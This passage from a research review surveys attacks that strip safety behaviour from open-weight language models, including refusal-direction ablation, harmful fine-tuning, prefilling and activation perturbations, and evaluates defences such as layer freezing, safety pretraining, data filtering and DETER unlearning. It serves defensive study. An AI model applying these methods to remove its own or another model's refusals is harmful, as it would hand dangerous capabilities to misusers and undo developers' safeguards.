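On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. With ART applied on top of TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. So the two kinds of protection can be combined, but an attacker who fails with one method can still try the other.

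### Fine-tuning with the attacker's settings tuned

That fine-tuning test used one fixed recipe. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Six of the attacks fine-tune on harmful data, two fine-tune on harmless data, and one perturbs the embeddings. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

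The limit on lost ability matters for the same reason as the composite score. A model that complies with harmful requests is much less useful to a criminal if it has lost much of its ability. Without the limit, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. The most damaging attack, which fine-tunes a model to be easy to jailbreak, averaged 0.84. Size didn't help in a smaller test. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 under a fine-tuning attack with 64 examples, and the 8B version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

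Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B, with weights released by the original developers: ReFAT, rerouting, LAT, TAR and the contrastive training of Simko and colleagues. The contrastive model averaged 0.85 under the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, versus about 45% for the undefended model.

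Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. To test whether the defences had failed because their developers assumed a weaker attacker, they limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then tuned two of the defences against it. Booster, one of the two, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this limited attack. Against full-strength fine-tuning, both defences still left scores of at least 0.82 on every model.

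### Where a few harmful examples do their damage

Companies that sell fine-tuning have another option, which is to lock part of the model. If refusal depends on certain layers, the company can freeze those and let the customer's data change the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this idea in October. (They overlap with the group behind *Skin-Deep*.)

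They fine-tuned six models on up to 100 harmful examples, which was enough to remove refusal. To find which layers were responsible, they ran each fine-tuned model alongside the original and replaced its activations at one layer with the original's, at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned when they did this near the middle of the model's 32 layers. The upper layers had changed too, but they could still produce a refusal when given the original model's activations. This suggests that defences should protect the lower half.

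So they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. The original model had refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests, but after this attack it refused at most 1%. Replacing activations halfway up the model no longer restored refusal, which now came back only with replacements from layer 27 or 28. With the lower layers frozen, training had broken refusal in the upper ones. Freezing failed in the same way on the other five models, where refusal was close to zero after training on 100 examples.

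Freezing the layers made some replies safer in ways that refusal rates don't measure. A safety classifier rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's replies unsafe after the ordinary attack, and 23% to 63% with the layers frozen. Across the six models, the share of replies that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these replies included a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, it preserved refusal after 10 harmful examples but not after 25. In a mixed dataset of 100 examples, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5 were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15 were. This could protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker would use more.

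Lee and colleagues got similar results when repairing models afterwards. Removing the two largest components of the weight update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama, just training for longer before the repair reduced the recovery to about a third of the original refusal rate, and an attacker who knew about the repair reduced it to zero.

The most interesting result for the debate about depth is that a probe trained on the original model's activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after the fine-tuning attack. Its accuracy scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. Probes also worked on three base models without safety training, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions. This suggests that most of the ability to recognise a harmful request comes from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a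 few harmful examples mainly stops the model from acting on it. The probes were tested only on requests, so they don't show what happens partway through a reply.

### Why results for the same method conflict

LAT looks excellent in some papers and useless in others, but the results mostly agree when the attack is the same. LAT stopped prefilling but not ablation both in Xie and colleagues' tests and in Brugere and colleagues' comparison of eight models. In the eight-model comparison, mean harm with LAT was 0.003 under prefilling and 0.436 under ablation. It was 0.043 under ACE, the lowest of the seven defences, but 0.506 under Heretic, where LAT ranked fourth.

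The model matters as well. LAT's harm score under ablation was 0.206 on the small OLMo-2 and 0.813 on Qwen3-14B.

The results for ReFAT conflict. In its developers' tests, ReFAT greatly reduced the damage from removing Mistral's refusal directions. The version that Brugere and colleagues built scored 0.588 on Mistral under ablation, compared with 0.720 for no defence, and over all eight models it did worse than no defence. The original test used a milder form of ablation, and the rebuilt version learned from different examples of refusals. Either difference could explain much of the gap. Hossain and colleagues had the original ReFAT weights for Llama-3-8B, but none of their nine attacks used ablation. Running a strong ablation attack on those weights could resolve much of the disagreement.

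A modest benefit can appear or disappear depending on which judge scores the replies. When GPT-4o-mini scored the TamperBench replies, contrastive training made no difference to the average harm from malicious attacks. With a smaller classifier trained for the same task, average harm was 0.70 with the defence and 0.76 without it. Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B in two experiments that both used BeaverTails requests but had different judges, and reported success rates of 85% and 99%.

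Some of these disagreements come from replies that are neither refusals nor harmful. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests with both a refusal detector and a safety classifier. The two conflicted on 9,653 replies, 92% of which were safe but contained no recognisable refusal. A study that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will overstate how often attacks produce harmful replies.

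Finally, some attackers make more effort than others. On Llama-3-8B, rerouting withstood the attack when Xie and colleagues removed the model's own direction once, but not when Muhamed and colleagues estimated the direction repeatedly. None of the five attacks in this comparison repeats its estimate, so most of the defences would probably look worse against an attack that did.

### What developers report before release

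Developers of open-weight models could run such tests themselves before publishing the weights, while they can still decide against it. In a 2025 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Most technical reports for the other models contained no tampering tests of any kind.

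The review also found that defences perform much worse in outside tests than their developers report. Papers that propose a defence often say it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might not deter anyone, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

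## 2025 to 2026: building safety in before refusal training

All the defences described so far start from a model that has finished pretraining and can already write harmful answers. Some researchers think that is too late and that robustness has to come from pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, sum up the argument as "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that post-training makes a model less likely to produce the harmful text it learned in pretraining but doesn't remove the ability. Anything that undoes post-training would therefore bring the harmful text back.

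Harmless fine-tuning can restore harmful capabilities, which is the best evidence that late training only suppresses what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The suppression quickly stopped working. The model could hardly have learned that material from Wikipedia so fast, so it must have had the knowledge all along.

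Safety training that starts early is not necessarily robust. A developer can use pretraining to teach safe behaviour, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model that learned early to refuse may still know how to make a weapon, in which case an attacker who disables its refusals will get the answer. The same attack exposes little if the model never learned how to make one.

### Teaching safe behaviour early

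Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for harm from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the dangers of their subject. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and the researchers also turned these into "moral education" articles.

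All the models then received the usual safety training. To test how much of it lasted, the group fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics and then sent them harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
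| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe pages made the model less safe, perhaps because its training data then had no examples of what it was supposed to refuse. Each of the later additions helped.

Adding a special marker and a search procedure that uses it brought the rate down to about 8%. During pretraining, the researchers inserted the marker at random places in unsafe text, so the model learned to expect it around harmful content. When the model writes a reply, the procedure, called Safe Beam Search, keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. This is one of the more direct comparisons of early and late training, although pretraining also gave the model much more marked text to learn from. The method is less useful for open-weight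 models, since whoever runs the model can turn the search procedure off.

### Safety pretraining under direction ablation

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, released in October 2025, used a harsher test than training on mathematics. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, removed a direction from the activations of six of these 1.7-billion-parameter models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit, and GPT-5 judged whether the model refused.

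| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | Fell |
| Safe pages only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten pages | Fell on many prompts, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten pages, plus refusals | Fell less |
| Safe and rewritten pages, plus markers | Changed little |
| All of these | Changed least |

The researchers conclude that mixing safety ingredients spreads safety over more of the model's internal representation, which makes it harder to remove with one edit. They also call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, but none of the six models had refusals as its only safety ingredient. The study used 50 harmful prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points, and it reports no error bars. Small differences between the better models therefore mean little.

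The direction they removed has a bigger problem. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the results and took the direction of greatest variation. Subtracting each group's average erases the difference between the groups. Suppose two harmful requests sit at (3, 2) and (3, 6) and two harmless ones at (1, 2) and (1, 6), where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is topic. After the subtraction, both groups sit at (0, −2) and (0, 2). Only topic still varies, so ablation would remove topic and leave refusal intact.

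The edit reduced refusals in several models, including Llama-3.3, but had no effect on Qwen3-14B. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, however, ordinary direction ablation succeeded 90.7% of the time on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The ranking in the table may therefore not hold against ordinary direction ablation. The six models are public, so somebody could settle this with little effort by ablating the difference-in-means direction.

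### Whether earlier is better

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. The training data contained only safe pages for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of those tokens, and the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals for any remaining tokens.

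Under ordinary sampling, models tested straight after pretraining were safest when the safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and least safe when there was none. After mathematics training, starting the safety data at about 20% worked best. Safe Beam Search generally worked best when the data was included from the start of pretraining, probably because the method depends on how well the model has learned the marker. Against GCG, however, it worked better when the data began at 20% or 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference to how well the models resisted GCG.

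Linear probes separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in the models that had the safety data from the beginning, but other models behaved more safely under ordinary sampling. Here too, better recognition of harm did not always come with better refusal.

A model that starts at 60% also sees only 40% as much of the safety mixture, so timing is hard to separate from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently give safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. They did not ablate the refusal direction in any of the models, and they measured over-refusal on everyday instructions, which models rarely refuse.

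### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological weapons. A keyword filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. The strict version discarded all flagged documents, 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of them in the last stage of pretraining.

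The group tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons research but not itself dangerous. On a set chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the filtered models got 34% to 35%. Guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed scores on unrelated subjects.

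The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences in the comparison. The researchers also searched for perturbations to the activations at five layers, the test closest to the attacks in the rest of this report. These perturbations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work when the models couldn't see the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations brought out shortcuts for picking an option rather than hidden knowledge. None of the models had gone through refusal training, so there was no trained refusal for an attacker to remove.

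The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle, since the benchmark and the harmless texts they used for fine-tuning cost more than $200,000 to make. They don't know how much harder it would be to assemble dangerous material.

They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, hoping to make relearning even harder. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

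### Knowledge in the prompt, and harms that need none

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers prevented much of this, and the two defences together stopped more attacks than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

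The researchers point out that someone who can find the text can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring when the user has a technical paper they can't follow, because language models are good at explaining papers. The problem also matters more now that models routinely search the web themselves.

A model can fulfill many harmful requests without special knowledge. If it can write a friendly letter, it can write a threatening one, and filtering its training data could not remove that ability without removing most of its command of language. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model from *Safety Pretraining* whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of compliance.

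Their explanation is that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with a harmful request. That would also explain why training on safe pages alone backfired for Maini and colleagues. This hypothesis is based on a handful of small models, but if it is right, developers will still need robust refusals for harassment, fraud and many other harms, however well they filter.

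### DETER: unlearning while the model learns

A finer filter removes single tokens from the training data and leaves the rest of each document in place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way would need 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model on medical text, and that the effect grows with scale. This figure is for training on the filtered data, so it doesn't measure how much computation an attacker would need, because an attacker would supply medical text.

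Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, released in November, measured how much text the attacker needs. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. Filtering alone gives the model no signal about how to behave on medical text, so they added one. Pretraining ran as usual on the remaining text, and after every 50 steps the model took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents:

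ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

Here L is the loss on the next token, ∇L its gradient with respect to the weights θ, η the learning rate and c the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps in between repair damage to everything else. (The real optimiser also rescales the gradients, with separate running statistics for the two kinds of step.)

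They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted the fine-tuning tokens it needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting unseen PubMed text. The table gives that count in millions. RMU is an unlearning method applied after pretraining. It pushes activations on medical text towards a random vector.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
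|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The comparison with RMU supports the case for acting early. In the largest model, RMU initially damaged medical answers more than DETER did, raising the loss on them by 4.69 compared with 4.09. But the attacker needed only a fourteenth as much text to undo RMU as to undo DETER. A model's apparent ignorance at release is therefore a poor guide to how long that ignorance will last. The two methods used the same amount of medical text but differ in more than timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting early.

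Starting suppression earlier in pretraining did not make the model more resistant to relearning. In the 521-million-parameter model, relearning took 13.5 times as much training after suppression from the start as after filtering, and 16.0 times as much after suppression from the 60% mark. But starting earlier did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute numbers are small. At the largest model size, 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the pretraining data, and the attacker recovered the unfiltered model's PubMed loss under every method. By the end of a longer attack, token filtering had caught up with DETER on medical questions.

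Filtering alone gave way after 0.1 million tokens here and resisted 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting PubMed papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while the questions in *Deep Ignorance* required particular facts. The filters, subjects and model sizes also differed. So a ratio of 20 on the PubMed measure doesn't mean an attacker would need 20 times as long to get a usable answer about a weapon.

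### Control learned in pretraining under activation attacks

A model could also learn during pretraining to obey a control signal that the text it reads can't override. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, also released in November, built a 3-billion-parameter model called Mancelle-3B around this idea. They start from the observation that an ordinary model has to guess from the text what kind of document it is writing:

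P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) · P(f | text)

where the sum runs over the possible kinds f. Suppose a harmful word has a probability of 0.9 in a compliant reply and 0.01 in a refusal. If the model thinks there is a 5% chance that it is writing a compliant reply, the word gets 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05. An attacker who prefills a few agreeable words might raise that 5% to 95%, and the word's probability goes to about 0.86. If f came from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, it would stay at 0.01.

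Mancelle-3B receives f through a separate channel. During pretraining, a second network read a list of features describing the next stretch of text, and the main model learned to use them. Information flows only one way, so the text can't change the channel's contents. An operator steers the finished model by setting the features.

The researchers steered the model towards 50 concepts, such as rental services or ecological interactions, and attacked the steering. When attacked with automatically written prompts, the model kept 88% to 92% of the concept's strength in its replies, depending on how the researchers set the features. Two other open models that had only been instructed to include the concept kept 19% and 26%.

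They also gave the attacker access to activations. The attacker subtracts a direction for the concept from the residual stream, as it would with the refusal direction. The table shows the largest share of the concept this attack removed while replies kept at least 80% of their original fluency. The ranges in the table cover three other open models.

| Method of control | Direction from difference in means | Direction from a linear probe |
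|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features set from examples | 39% | 15% |
| Mancelle-3B, features set from a description | 23% | 15% |
| Adding a difference-in-means vector | 51–65% | 24–46% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 35–43% | 21–31% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 10–16% | 7–17% |

Castillo and colleagues report in an appendix that control learned in pretraining ranked in the middle when compared with methods added afterwards, and that instructions in the prompt, which had collapsed under adversarial prompts, mostly lost less than Mancelle-3B did. A model can evidently learn to use a signal from the start of training and still represent the result in a form that an attacker can subtract.

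This bears only indirectly on refusal, because nobody trained Mancelle-3B to refuse through its control channel, and the attack subtracts a fixed amount at one layer rather than ablating a direction everywhere. But this result is a reason not to assume that early training produces a robust internal structure. A simpler problem for open-weight models is that whoever runs the model can set the channel to any value.

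### Small models and expensive mistakes

None of these pretraining experiments used a model larger than 7 billion parameters, and most used fewer than 2 billion. Token filtering and DETER both worked better as models grew, which is encouraging so far. However, Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for their largest model and pretrained each model only once. Larger models are also better at using text in the prompt, and they may be able to infer some of the filtered material from the text that remained in the training data. The trend could therefore continue or reverse at the scale of current products.

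The computation required limits how fast researchers can test these methods. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that O'Brien and colleagues used for training. But adding it to a finished model means training again from scratch, and training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took 128 GPUs about five days. DeepRefusal, by comparison, took 45 minutes on one GPU. Labelling can also take a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues used 5% to 10% of their computing budget on it, and estimate that it would have taken around half as much computation as pretraining if they hadn't reused the same text for nearly ten passes.

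The developer also has to decide what counts as dangerous before training begins. If a new kind of misuse appears later, the developer can address it through post-training within days, but can only filter the relevant data when training the next model. By mid-2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.
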